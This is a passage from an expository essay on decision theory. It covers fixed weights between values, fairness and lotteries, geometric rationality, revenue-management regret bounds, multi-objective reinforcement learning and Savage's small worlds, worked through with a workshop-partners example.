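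They also had to explain why a society that prefers to toss a coin would ever stop tossing. Once the coin has landed, their society, like Machina's mother with her one treat, no longer considers the two claims equal. In one of their examples, society divides two units of money and one indivisible unit of health between two people. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of expected utilities, so it tosses a coin for the health and plans to give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7.

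If the first person wins the health and society applies the product again, the original plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving all the money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30, so society revises the plan. If both people had foreseen this, each would have expected only 6.5. Epstein and Segal therefore have society update its formula after the toss, to *u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂. The added terms reflect what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The original plan now scores 172 and the revision 156, so society keeps the plan. With equal fixed weights, society would also keep it, by 14 to 13, and would need no record of the toss.

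In another objection, Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal agree that it needn't be. They imagine that organ transplants are safe and free and that society could pick someone at random to swap organs with each person whose organ fails. A utilitarian would be indifferent to this policy, but Epstein and Segal's society would reject it, provided that society regards the original risk of organ failure as a lottery in which everyone had an equal chance. But their theory doesn't determine when society should start counting lotteries, or with what weights, and its decision on the policy can depend on both.

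Another reply to Diamond counts the toss as part of the outcome, as Hammond's defenders do. This is possible with Nisan's values because they are functions of whole histories of the world, and a history includes whether Alice won the last candy on a toss or somebody handed it to her. Fairness then becomes a third value with its own fixed weight.

The theorem needs convexity, which the candy example lacks. Each policy's yields are listed as (Alice, Bob, fairness), where fairness is 1 if a coin decides and 0 otherwise. Giving the candy to Alice yields (1, 0, 0), and giving it to Bob yields (0, 1, 0). Convexity requires some policy that yields their average, (½, ½, 0), but tossing the coin yields (½, ½, 1). This is harmless here because the toss is at least as good as the average on all three measures.

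The problem arises when randomising makes things worse. Suppose two people hate having their fate decided by lot, so any lottery lowers each person's utility by 1 unit. Their options are (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4). An even toss between the extremes yields (1, 1) instead of (2, 2), and no other lottery beats the middle option for both people. As in the earlier example of an agent that can't randomise, the middle option is Pareto optimal, but no weights make it the best.

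Nisan avoided the problem by placing the agent and its coin outside the world, so that no value can depend on them. This restores convexity by excluding fairness from the values. Diamond's supporters can reject this and still keep most of the case for fixed weights. They can keep the weights fixed and use fairness to break ties, or they can give fairness a weight, as long as a lottery never yields less than the average of the options it mixes.

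### Whether one agent in different possible worlds is one claimant

Most people accept that a person's possible gains can make up for that person's possible losses. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, explain why with the case of Albert, a ten-year-old with poor sight. If no one intervenes, his sight is equally likely to become perfect or to get somewhat worse. His utility is 0.8 now, and it would be 1 with perfect sight and 0.8 − *l* if his sight got worse, where *l* is at most 0.2. A stranger who could prevent both changes but doesn't can tell Albert that not intervening was the best choice for him given what anyone knew.

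Suppose that Bob, another child with equally poor sight, has the chance of the gain, and Albert has only the risk of the loss. The stranger can then tell Albert only that he bore the risk for Bob's sake, which is a much weaker justification. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that Albert's two possible futures have a unity that the futures of two children lack, even though only one of Albert's will happen. This argument supports the workshop plan, because each partner could gain or lose by it. But Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey add that doing what is in everyone's expected interest can still be wrong when people may end up unequal, and the workshop plan always leaves one partner with 4 and the other with nothing.

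Some philosophers defend views that give this unity less importance. On the *Priority View*, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose we measure how much Albert's situation matters by the square root of his utility, and *l* is 0.18. Leaving him alone raises his expected utility from 0.8 to 0.81, but lowers the average square root from 0.8944 to 0.8937. The Priority View then favours stepping in, even though this lowers Albert's expected utility and affects nobody else. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) concedes that the view may disregard the unity of the individual, but argues that the case against it is much weaker than it looks.

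The mathematician Scott Garrabrant questions the agent's unity more directly in his posts on geometric rationality. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a post that restates his ideas, describes the agent as a team whose members each hold a share of the decision-making power. The team follows the Nash rule with these shares as exponents, just as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used credences as exponents. Garrabrant applies the rule to whole policies.

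His best-known example is a married couple choosing between Atlanta, which the wife prefers, and Boston, which the husband prefers. Suppose the husband gains 1 in Atlanta and 4 in Boston, while the wife gains 3 in Atlanta and 1 in Boston. If these are the only options, they choose Boston, where the product of their gains is 4, compared with 3 in Atlanta. But suppose there is an even chance that they will move to San Francisco instead, which is worth 9 to him and 1 to her, and they must decide in advance where to go if that falls through. Their expected gains, his listed first, are then (5, 2) if they pick Atlanta and (6.5, 1) if they pick Boston. Atlanta now has the higher product, 10 compared with 6.5, because the chance of San Francisco already gives the husband a large expected gain.

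The couple violates independence, since a chance of San Francisco changes how it ranks the other two cities. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* takes this idea from Garrabrant and applies it to whole economies. Someone who spends heavily to prepare for an event has less influence if the event doesn't happen, so adding a chance of the event changes what the economy will favour if it doesn't happen. Neither example contradicts the premise about expected amounts. The husband's possible gain in San Francisco makes up for his loss in Atlanta, which the premise allows.

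Garrabrant's stronger claim is that some preferences don't extend to other possible worlds at all. A person may care equally about doing good in every world they might turn out to live in, but want to play games only in the world they are actually in. If they miss out on play in that world, the fact that they would have played all day had things gone differently doesn't make up for it.

A small model shows the difference this makes. Two worlds are equally likely. A full day's work does 2 units of good in the high-leverage world and 1 unit in the low-leverage world. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the day that the person works in each, and let the wish to do good have two thirds of the say. If the wish to play counts as one member of the team, the person maximises

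(2*a* + *b*)²(2 − *a* − *b*).

The maximum is at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the person works all day in the high-leverage world and plays all day in the other. If the wish to play is a separate member in each world, with a sixth of the say each, the person maximises

(2*a* + *b*)⁴(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

At the maximum, 1 − *a* = *S*/8 and 1 − *b* = *S*/4, where *S* = 2*a* + *b*. Substituting these into *S* gives *S* = 3 − *S*/2, so *S* = 2, *a* = 3/4 and *b* = 1/2.

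| Plan | Work in the high-leverage world | Work in the low-leverage world | Expected good | Expected play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim to play across both worlds | All day | None | 1 | 0.5 |
| A separate claim to play in each world | 3/4 of the day | 1/2 of the day | 1 | 0.375 |
| An alternative that fixed weights favour | All day | 1/10 of the day | 1.05 | 0.45 |

A defender of fixed weights will point to the last two rows, where an agent with separate claims gets less good and less play, in expectation, than it could have had.

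Garrabrant's supporters can answer that it wouldn't be for nothing, because the alternative takes all the play away from the person in the high-leverage world, and extra play in the other world doesn't make up for their loss. If play in each world is a separate value, the plan with separate claims is Pareto optimal. The fungibility theorem then supplies weights for it: 2 on good, 4 on play in the high-leverage world and 2 on play in the low-leverage world. Relative to good, play counts twice as much in the high-leverage world as in the low-leverage world.

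The same move would also defend the workshop partners who bargain afresh. If the second partner in A and the second partner in B are separate claimants, giving the first partner the whole day in A harms someone whom no gain in B can compensate. Any policy made up of Pareto optimal options is then Pareto optimal as a whole, so the theorem guarantees only the undisputed point that every situation has some weights of its own.

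Much depends on whether the claims are separate, and one way to find out is to ask the person before they know which world they are in. They might already prefer a fairly even spread of play across the worlds to a larger expected amount concentrated in one. In that case the amount of play isn't a value by the definition, and rescaling solves the problem. With weights of 2 on good and 1 on the natural logarithm of play in both worlds, the person works 3/4 of the day in one and 1/2 in the other, as in Garrabrant's model. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* mentions that logarithms turn the product into a sum, but calls it puzzling that anyone would want to maximise the logarithm of something they value. A person might want to do this for play because the first hour of a game is usually worth more than the tenth.

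The two accounts give different results when the stakes change. If work did ten times as much good in both worlds, someone with those fixed weights would play for only 2.5% of the day in the high-leverage world and 5% in the other. Someone who follows Garrabrant's rule would keep the same hours, because multiplying all the good by ten doesn't change where the product is largest. A person who thinks higher stakes should reduce their playing time has a reason to prefer fixed weights.

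Garrabrant's rule also leaves more for the agent to settle, because each claim needs a zero point from which to measure gains. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* lists how to set that point as an unsolved problem, along with the fact that discovering a new option can reverse a preference between old ones.

If the claims are separate even before the person knows which world they are in, the argument for fixed weights fails for play and for anything else that matters only in the actual world. It still holds for values that extend across worlds, such as the good the person does. The workshop partners have less reason to make the exception, since each can accept the plan today on behalf of the person they will be in either situation. They have even less reason if they use the workshop every day, because the second partner then gets nothing on A days but actually gets 4 on B days, and over many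 days each partner's average is close to 2.

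## Whether the weights can be computed in advance

The partners can accept a plan today only if someone can work one out. Savage, who proposed treating the choice of a policy as a single decision, thought nobody could do this for a whole life. It would mean listing every way you could live from now on, in the smallest detail, along with everything that might be true of the world, and then picking one policy on the spot. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, not because people might later regret their plan. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

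How much this counts against fixed weights depends on what the agent has to compute, since finding the weights and finding the best policy for given weights are separate calculations.

### Two calculations

Suppose an agent acts ten times, choosing between two actions each time, and makes one of two possible observations between each action and the next. There is one decision point for the first action, two for the second, four for the third, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. A policy picks one of two actions at every point, so there are 2^1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits.

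An agent with fixed weights can use *backward induction* to choose a policy without comparing every policy. It starts at the last decision points, picks the action with the larger weighted total at each, and records that total. One step earlier, it adds each action's immediate weighted yield to the average of the totals that might follow, and again picks the action with the larger result. It works back to the first decision this way, visiting each point once. If earlier actions affect what later ones yield, the agent must also distinguish points by its past actions. There are then 349,525 points, but it still visits each only once.

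The method works because a weighted sum adds up over time and averages over chance, so the best action at one point doesn't depend on what would have happened on another branch. But if the partners apply the Nash rule once to whole policies, how much one more unit for the second partner counts depends on what each partner expects from all the other points, so they can't settle any point by itself.

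Backward induction can still be far too slow. With forty steps instead of ten, there are more than a trillion points even if earlier actions don't matter. Chess has only one value, winning, so there are no weights to choose, but nobody can work through all its positions.

However, an agent with fixed weights often doesn't need to work through every situation in advance. If its choice in one situation doesn't affect the others, it can wait to see which situation arises and solve only that one. A partner who finds materials for A compares 4 with 1 and never has to think about B. Savage's verdict applies to writing out a complete plan, but the partners can use the weights to follow such a plan without writing it out.

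The partners do have to think about every situation when they choose the weights. Suppose they want a ratio that gives them equal expected gains. They can guess a ratio, find the best policy for it by backward induction, and see what each of them would get. If the second partner would get too little, they raise the weight on value 2. A higher weight never lowers the expected amount of value 2, so they can halve the range of possible ratios with each trial. Twenty trials narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. In the ten-step problem, this takes about 20,000 visits to decision points, plus a lottery at the end if the right ratio leaves a tie.

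The arithmetic is therefore manageable in a problem of this size, provided the partners already know how likely each situation is and what each of them could get from it. If they can't say which division they would accept until they see the possibilities, they need to compute the whole frontier rather than one point on it.

### Wei Dai's choice between two methods

Nisan's argument for fixed weights explicitly set computational difficulties aside. In the comments, Wei Dai welcomed this caveat but thought the conclusion needed it too. He saw himself as choosing between two methods of making decisions. The first was optimal in some respects but ignored the problems of staying consistent over time and of *logical uncertainty* (uncertainty about the results of calculations one hasn't done). The second was his evolved ability to make decisions, which was very imperfect but probably took both problems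 into account to some degree. He thought it reasonable to stay with the second for now.

Nisan agreed in general, but made an exception for the advice that small donors should give everything to the best cause. Once donors understand the argument for this, they may trace their wish to split their money among causes to motives they don't endorse, or to habits that suited the conditions in which humans evolved but not this problem. If so, they have a good reason to overrule that wish.

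A small donation hardly changes how much good the next euro will do, so if the first euro does more good at one charity, the last one probably does too. If one charity does 3 units of good per euro and another does 2, splitting €100 evenly does 250 units of good, while giving it all to the first does 300. The calculation is very short because the donor needs only these two rates. But when the charities serve different values, the donor also needs an exchange rate between those values, which the theorem doesn't supply.

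Wei Dai accepted the advice as a reasonable improvement but didn't see how it depended on the theorem. He thought people could probably find local improvements to their ordinary judgement, which is very different from replacing it with maximising a weighted sum.

I think Wei Dai is right that the charity example supports only local improvements. The theorem still helps people find them, because it gives them a reason to look for situations where they accept very different exchange rates. If the workshop partners know roughly how likely A and B are, they can find the trade between the two without listing any other situations or choosing weights for the rest of their lives.

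Neither Nisan nor Wei Dai had figures for how much a rough method loses compared with an exact one. Researchers who study how airlines sell seats have worked on a closely related question for decades and can answer it quite precisely.

### Prices for scarce capacity

An airline has a fixed number of seats on each flight. Customers arrive one at a time, each offering a fare for one or more flights, and the airline must immediately accept or reject each offer. This problem is called *network revenue management*. In theory the airline could solve it by backward induction, but Bumpensanti and Wang (2018), in *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management*, explain that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of flights.

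The usual shortcut is to assume that demand will equal its average and find the best plan for that level of demand. The solution includes a price for each scarce resource, equal to the revenue that one more unit would add. *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation* (2026) traces the simplest use of these prices to a 1998 paper by Talluri and van Ryzin. An airline computes the prices once, then accepts a customer if the fare covers the total price of the seats the customer would use. This is a fixed-weight rule for trading revenue now against seats kept for later.

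Bumpensanti and Wang give an example with two classes of customers. On average, one customer of each class arrives per period, and each wants one seat. If the first class pays 2, the second pays 1, and the airline has 1.5 seats per period, the plan for average demand accepts all the high-fare customers and half the low-fare ones. An extra seat would go to a low-fare customer, so the price of a seat is 1. At that price the airline is indifferent about selling to low-fare customers, so it needs another rule, such as accepting each with probability one half.

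Suppose the airline has 1,500 seats and follows this rule for 1,000 periods. The number of customers it tries to accept averages 1,500, with a standard deviation of about 39, so it sometimes runs out of seats early and sometimes has seats left over. On average, about 15 seats stay empty. With a hundred times as many periods and seats, the average number of empty seats is only ten times as large, so the loss from never recomputing grows with the square root of the number of periods, *T*.

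The airline can do better by recomputing as it goes. If it has sold 540 high-fare and 250 low-fare seats by the halfway point, 710 remain. It expects another 500 high-fare customers, which leaves 210 seats for about 500 low-fare customers, so it should now accept 42% of them instead of half. The price of a seat is still 1, and only the way the airline breaks the tie has changed.

Jasin and Kumar proved in 2012 that recomputing like this can keep the total loss below a fixed bound, no matter how long the horizon is. They assumed that customers arrive at random at known average rates, and they assumed *nondegeneracy*, which here means that small changes in capacity or demand don't change which limits matter in the best plan. The example satisfies this at 1.5 seats per period, because the price stays at 1 if capacity changes slightly.

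Nondegeneracy fails when the airline has exactly one seat per period. The plan for average demand gives every seat to a high-fare customer. One more seat would raise revenue by 1 and one fewer would lower it by 2, so any price between 1 and 2 fits the plan, just as many ratios fit the corner at (2, 2) in the workshop. Bumpensanti and Wang proved that without nondegeneracy, the loss from recomputing every period can grow with the square root of *T*, as it does when the airline never recomputes.

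Recomputing can even do harm. When Bumpensanti and Wang simulated the one-seat case with fares of 5 and 1, the airline lost more by recomputing every period than by keeping its first plan. Whenever high-fare arrivals fell behind their average, the new plan sold low-fare customers some seats that later high-fare customers might have bought.

Their remedy is to recompute rarely and to ignore small adjustments. Over a million periods, the airline first recomputes when 100,000 are left, next when about 14,700 are left, and then at ever shorter intervals, about 15 times in all. Except in the last stretch, it also rounds acceptance probabilities that are near 0 or 1. In the first stretch, it treats a probability below about 3% as zero. Recomputing rarely and rounding together keep the loss bounded even without nondegeneracy.

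Vera and Banerjee (2019), in *The Bayesian Prophet*, reached a similar bound with a different method. At each arrival, the decision maker estimates which action someone who knew the future would be least likely to regret, and takes it. They assume a known arrival process and a finite number of customer types, but do not require nondegeneracy.

Bounds of this kind require a rule that responds to events. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) studies an employer who can hire a limited number of candidates and must decide on each in turn. An adaptive rule keeps the employer's loss bounded, but under the best non-adaptive rule the loss generally grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

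More recently, researchers have tried to get the same bounds with less computing. Li and Zhang (2026), in *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret*, report that the method of He and colleagues (2025) needs to solve the planning problem only once. A simple formula then adjusts the prices each period according to how much capacity customers have used. Li and Zhang's method improves the current plan by one small step per period without ever solving the planning problem, and it can learn the arrival probabilities along the way.

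They also tested it on a problem with about 10¹¹ combinations of customer type and action, too large to solve outright. The method lost 0.26% over 10⁸ periods, compared with 1.95% for an established method that updates prices.

| How the decision maker plans | Source | Main assumptions | Loss over *T* periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes prices once | Talluri and van Ryzin | Known, independent demand | Up to order √*T* |
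| Recomputes every period | Jasin and Kumar | Known arrival rates, nondegeneracy | Bounded |
| Recomputes every period | Bumpensanti and Wang | Known arrival rates | Up to order √*T* |
| Recomputes rarely and rounds | Bumpensanti and Wang | Known arrival rates | Bounded |
| Takes the action least likely to cause regret | Vera and Banerjee | Known arrival process, finitely many types | Bounded |
| Computes once, then adjusts prices by formula | He and colleagues | Known probabilities, a condition equivalent to nondegeneracy | Bounded |
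| Improves the plan by small steps | Li and Zhang | Finitely many types, probabilities may be unknown | Bounded |

Some methods fall between these extremes, with losses that grow with the logarithm of *T*. *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) cites two from 2014 that recompute while learning demand. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) obtains a logarithmic bound for a seller who knows the demand, solves the planning problem once and then corrects for deviations from the forecast.

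Bounded losses aren't always possible. Zhang (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption*, considers requests whose rewards and sizes can take any value in a range. In one example, both are spread evenly between 1 and 2, so the average size is 1.5. If capacity is exactly 1.5 per period, every price per unit from 0 to 1/2 fits the plan for average demand, and any policy that can't see the future loses an amount that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of *T*. If capacity is 1.4 per period, only one price fits, and there is a policy whose loss grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of *T*.

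Some firms don't have time to recompute prices. *Certified-Gap Dual-Price Policies for Real-Time Truckload Bid Acceptance with Relocating, Clock-Constrained Resources* (2026) computes prices beforehand for accepting or rejecting truckload bids, because answers are due within microseconds and solving the planning problem at each decision would take too long. Such a firm may do better with prices fixed at the start, even though they lose more per decision in theory.

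### What recomputing corrects

The airline wants revenue throughout, and a seat matters to it only because someone will pay for it. So these results don't by themselves favour re-choosing weights, even though prices that respond to events usually beat prices that don't.

Let *R*(*c*, *t*) be the largest revenue the airline can expect with *c* seats and *t* customers still to come. The exact price of a seat, when the airline is deciding on a customer and *t* more will follow, is

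*R*(*c*, *t*) − *R*(*c* − 1, *t*).

Suppose one seat is left and two customers are still to come, each equally likely to offer 2 or 1. The airline expects 1.5 if it keeps the seat for the last customer, so the price is 1.5 when the first customer arrives, and the airline should refuse an offer of 1. No one follows the last customer, so the price then falls to 0 and the airline should accept any offer. If it kept the price at 1.5, it would refuse a last offer of 1 and fly with an empty seat.

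The airline could have written both prices into a table before the first customer arrived. Both prices belong to one policy, which maximises one fixed objective. Real airlines can't fill in the whole table, so they estimate each entry when they need it. When they recompute an entry, they replace an old estimate with a better one.

The Nash rule's weights in the workshop also change with the situation, from 1:4 in A to 4:1 in B. But partners with unlimited time to calculate wouldn't write those weights into their plan, because both expect more from giving the day to whoever can use it. The relevant difference is whether the best plan made at the start would already include the change. It generally would for prices of scarce capacity, but not for weights between the partners, as long as they share a prior and can keep the plan.

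This still allows the partners to correct miscalculated weights. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9 and the partners agree to apply the Nash rule once, to whole policies. The right ratio is 1:4, with a lottery that gives the second partner about 28% of the day in A. If they miscalculate and settle on 1:5, the second partner gets every day and the first gets nothing. Correcting the ratio returns them to the plan they meant to choose. The arrival of A gives them no reason to change the ratio, because they had already taken that possibility into account.

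In practice, the two kinds of revision can be hard to tell apart, because a partner who is about to lose has a motive to look for mistakes. The partners could deal with this by checking their arithmetic only on agreed dates, before they know what materials will arrive.

Even an agent working alone may do better if it limits how often it recomputes. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (Chen, 2026) studies problems in which each action changes a state that affects later rewards, such as a customer's trust in a retailer. A good plan may let trust fall for a while because it includes a step that restores it. If the retailer recomputes after trust has fallen, the new plan may be built to avoid low trust altogether and so have no step for restoring it.

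In the worst cases Chen found, recomputing every round loses an amount proportional to *T*, while recomputing at a few scheduled times loses only on the order of √*T*. These cases involve degeneracy, and with a nondegenerate plan both methods can keep the loss bounded. Chen measures losses against the value of the plan for average demand. Vera and Banerjee show that this value can exceed what perfect foresight would earn by order √*T*, so some of the √*T* loss is unavoidable, but the loss proportional to *T* comes from recomputing every round. The retailer's values never change in these cases, and the loss occurs because the approximate method discards part of a plan whose parts were worthwhile only together.

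### Planning before anyone knows the weights

Sometimes an agent has time to plan but doesn't yet know the weights. Researchers in *multi-objective reinforcement learning* study this problem. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a policy from numerical rewards, and in the multi-objective kind it receives a separate reward for each value. The machine can prepare a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible choice of weights. When someone supplies the weights, it looks up the best policy for them.

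*Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the *convex coverage set* as the achievable returns that maximize some weighted sum. In the workshop, with A and B equally likely, three policies yield (2.5, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.5). Whatever the weights, one of these three policies is best.

A method called *optimistic linear support* finds such a set without listing every policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a version of it to plan how to reconfigure an electricity grid. For the workshop, the method would work as follows.

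1. Put all the weight on value 1 and then all of it on value 2. The best policies yield (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5).
2. Find the weights at which these two policies tie, which are equal weights. The best policy there yields (2, 2), and its total of 4 beats their 2.5, so add it to the set.
3. Find the weights at which the new policy ties with each of the others. These are 4:1 and 1:4, with the weight on value 1 first.
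4. Find the best policies for these weights. None of them scores higher than the policies already in the set, so the set is complete.

The method had to find a best policy only five times. The partners can see what each policy would give them before they commit to any weights. This partly addresses Wei Dai's concern that they would have to know the frontier first, since the method builds the frontier by solving a series of ordinary fixed-weight problems. Once they have chosen a policy from the set, they may not need its weights.

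The set can be enormous. In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) notes that when the planner knows the weights, backward induction takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible moves. But in one of Yang's constructions, a problem with 21 criteria can have more than a million outcomes, each of which is best for some weights.

Yang asks whether a planner can keep only some of the possible first moves and still do as well as possible for any weights. In one example, a dispatch hub must reserve departure bays before it learns how much its customers care about each of two criteria. Yang allows negative weights, so four outcomes matter: (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Two of the four bays can reach all four outcomes between them, so the hub can release the other two without loss. If neither weight could be negative, the hub would need just one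 bay, provided it can reach (2, 2).

For larger problems, even checking whether a proposed selection of first moves is adequate is hard. Yang proves that it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables, for which no efficient general method is known. Checking becomes feasible with a fixed number of criteria and small unit steps, but finding the smallest adequate selection is still hard with two or more criteria.

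Ties also limit coverage sets. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point out that methods based on weighted sums tend to find only the corners of the frontier. They train one neural network that takes a preference between the values as an input and produces a matching policy. Its objective penalises shortfalls from an ideal amount of each value, rather than using a weighted sum. The shortfalls are weighted by the preference, and the largest then count most. Kubo and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each preference leads to a single Pareto optimal result under this objective, and that the result changes gradually with the preference. On eight standard test tasks, their method had the best average rank among recent methods for covering the frontier.

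Their algorithm still relies on weighted sums. In each round, it takes the weights implied by the objective at the current policy and improves the policy for those weights, with a penalty for moving too far. The workshop example shows why the penalty is useful. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9 and the partners look for the Nash point among whole policies. Equal weights give them (3.6, 0.4), where the implied weights are 1:9. The best policy for those weights would take them to (0, 1.3), well past the solution, where the weights are 1:4. With smaller steps, they would approach the solution gradually. The weights would change in every round of the calculation, but the partners would carry out only the final policy.

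## What happens when a situation was not foreseen

A policy covers only the situations its makers thought of. The partners' schedule specifies what to do in A and B, but not on a morning when the delivery fits neither description. People can fail to foresee something in at least three ways. They may have considered a situation and given it a probability of zero, they may face a menu that never occurred to them, or they may find that they care about something they left off their list of values.

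### Three failures of foresight

Suppose the partners thought about a burst pipe, decided it couldn't happen, and gave it a probability of zero. Then the pipe bursts. They can give the day to the first partner for (3, 0), give it to the second for (0, 2), or lock up and go home with (0, 0). Because the plan's weighted total multiplies the utilities of whatever they do now by zero, a plan that has them lock up yields (2, 2) in expectation, the same as a plan that has them work. Both plans are Pareto optimal, and any act they choose now is consistent with an optimal plan.

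Partners who maximise an equally weighted sum in every situation will still take (3, 0). The theorem gives them no reason to, but it would if they had assigned the burst pipe any positive probability. So it's sensible to assign a positive probability to every situation one can describe.

Their beliefs are harder to repair. Bayes' rule finds the probability of a second burst given the first by dividing the probability of both by the probability of the first. Here that means dividing zero by zero. Critch's rule for parties with different priors has the same problem, because the parties' weights become 0:0 if both gave zero probability to what happened.

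When partners face a menu they had not imagined, they may discover that they agreed on a plan without agreeing on the weights behind it. Suppose one partner has always assumed that the ratio of the second partner's weight to the first's is 1, and the other has assumed that it is 3. Both ratios support (2, 2), so the difference has never shown. Then a new situation, N, offers (2, 0), (0, 1) and lotteries over them. At a ratio of 1, (2, 0) scores 2 and (0, 1) scores 1, so the first partner should get the day. At a ratio of 3, (2, 0) still scores 2 but (0, 1) scores 3, so the second partner should get it.

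The partners could ask what they would have agreed if they had foreseen N. Suppose N has probability *p*, and A and B split the remaining probability equally. If the partners apply the Nash rule once to whole policies, the implied ratio is 1/(1 − *p*). The first partner gets the day in N whenever *p* is below 1/2, so they don't need to know *p* exactly to decide who gets it. But the second partner can reply that they made no such agreement, and that a new bargain over N alone would give (1, 0.5).

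If the partners reopen the bargain for N alone, the result is still Pareto optimal ex ante. When *p* is 0.2, partners who keep to the plan in A and B and bargain again in N expect (1.8, 1.7). The agreement they would have made if they had foreseen N yields (2, 1.6), which is also Pareto optimal ex ante, but better for the first partner and worse for the second.

As with A and B, bargaining afresh is wasteful when surprises differ in their exchange rates. Let M be another unimagined menu, offering (1, 0), (0, 2) and lotteries over them. If N and M are equally likely, bargaining afresh in each gives both partners 0.75 on average, while equal weights give them both 1. The case for using standing weights in unforeseen situations therefore depends on expecting several surprises of different kinds, and on neither partner expecting most of them to favour the other.

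When the partners discover a new value, they have no weight for it. Suppose they learn that solvents used in the first partner's trade are making their apprentice ill. Giving the first partner the day in A still yields 4 units, but it also reduces the apprentice's health by 10 units. The old rule still scores this option at 4 against 1, because omitting a value has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. With equal weights on the partners' own gains, any weight above 0.3 on the apprentice's health would reverse the choice. The old plan gives the partners no way to tell whether that weight should be 0.1 or 1.

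The partners can apply the fungibility theorem again, now with three values. It will supply weights for whatever new policy they choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratio between the weights on the partners' own gains will stay the same. They have reason to keep that ratio if their ranking of options that are equally good for the apprentice hasn't changed.

### Savage's small worlds

One way to limit surprises is to fix weights only within a domain whose menus one knows well, as Nisan suggested for charity. That raises the question of whether one can safely consider part of a decision problem separately from the rest. Savage considered this in the case of Jones, who must choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping $1,000. The results of these choices are less certain than they look. The convertible may be worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and an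 illness in the family could make him wish he had kept the money.

In the *small world* of this decision, the convertible is a fixed prize. In the *grand world*, which includes everything that matters to Jones, it is an uncertain prospect. Savage asked when reasoning in the small world gives the same probabilities and utilities as reasoning in the grand world. He found that if the small world satisfies all his postulates, its utilities match those of the grand world, but its probabilities may not.

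To see how, let *g* and *h* be two prizes, with *h* the better one, and consider a bet that pays *h* if event *B* happens and *g* otherwise. Write *P* for the true probability and *E* for expected utility in the grand world. The bet is worth

*E*(*g*) + *E*(*h* − *g* | *B*) *P*(*B*),

where *E*(*h* − *g* | *B*) is how much better *h* is expected to be than *g* if *B* happens. Someone who treats the prizes as fixed will attribute any preference between bets to the probabilities alone. The probability that fits those preferences is

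*Q*(*B*) = *E*(*h* − *g* | *B*) *P*(*B*) / *E*(*h* − *g*).

For example, let *h* be a day in the workshop, *g* no day, and *B* a festival in town, with probability 1/2. A day in the workshop is worth 3 if there is a festival, because visitors buy the work, and 1 otherwise. Its average worth is therefore 2, and *Q*(*B*) is (3 × 1/2)/2 = 3/4.

Watching someone bet gives the same figure. A bet that wins a day if there is a festival is worth 1.5. A bet that wins a day if a spinning pointer lands in a marked zone is worth twice the probability of landing there, since the pointer has nothing to do with the festival. The two bets are equally good when that probability is 3/4. An observer who thinks a day is always worth the same will conclude that the person considers the festival 75% likely.

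Within the small world the two errors cancel, since 3/4 of an average day's value of 2 is 1.5, the right value for the bet. They no longer cancel when someone combines the small world's utilities with a probability from elsewhere. A partner who reads that the festival has an even chance, but still values a day at 2, will value the bet at 1 and might sell it for 1.2.

Savage called a small world that satisfies his postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*, and a *microcosm* only if its probabilities are also right. They are right when the expected difference between prizes is the same whatever happens in the small world. This condition seems to hold for a lottery with numbered tickets, because the winning number doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner. Savage thought people would rarely mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm. But he couldn't find a practical test that didn't require knowing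 a good deal about the grand world, and he saw this as a reason for caution.

The formula also shows when weights fixed inside a limited domain are reliable. Suppose one person runs the workshop and counts days of joinery and days of pottery as two values. If Savage's postulates hold, the formula must give the same *Q*(*B*) for every pair of prizes, so the festival must change the worth of joinery and pottery in the same proportion. Their exchange rate then stays the same, and one pair of weights works for every day, even if the probability inferred from the person's bets is wrong.

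The weights lead to worse choices when the festival matters more for one value than for the other. Suppose a joinery day is worth 3 with a festival and 1 without, while a pottery day is always worth 2. If a festival is as likely as not, the averages are equal, which suggests equal weights. The person then has to choose between one joinery day and 1.2 pottery days, whether or not there is a festival. Equal weights always favour pottery, which is worth 2.4. Choosing joinery when there is a festival and pottery when there isn't is worth 2.7 on average.

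The person can check a domain for this mistake by comparing the same bets with different prizes. With a joinery day as the prize, they would rather bet on the festival than on a pointer with a 60% chance, because the bets are worth 1.5 and 1.2. With a pottery day as the prize, the bets are worth 1 and 1.2, so they would rather bet on the pointer. This reversal violates one of Savage's postulates. If their preference reverses, they need separate weights for days with and without a festival, or a wider domain in which they weigh what the days are for.

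A change in the stakes can also mislead partners who are still choosing their weights, even if it affects both of them equally. Suppose each unit matters three times as much to both partners in A as in B. They take a probability of 1/2 from their supplier's records and apply the Nash rule once to whole policies. If they overlook the higher stakes, they get a ratio of 1. If they count them, their expected gains are 6 and 2, and the ratio is 3. The plan for A and B is the same either way, but the error changes what they do in N.

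### Whether the state space can always grow

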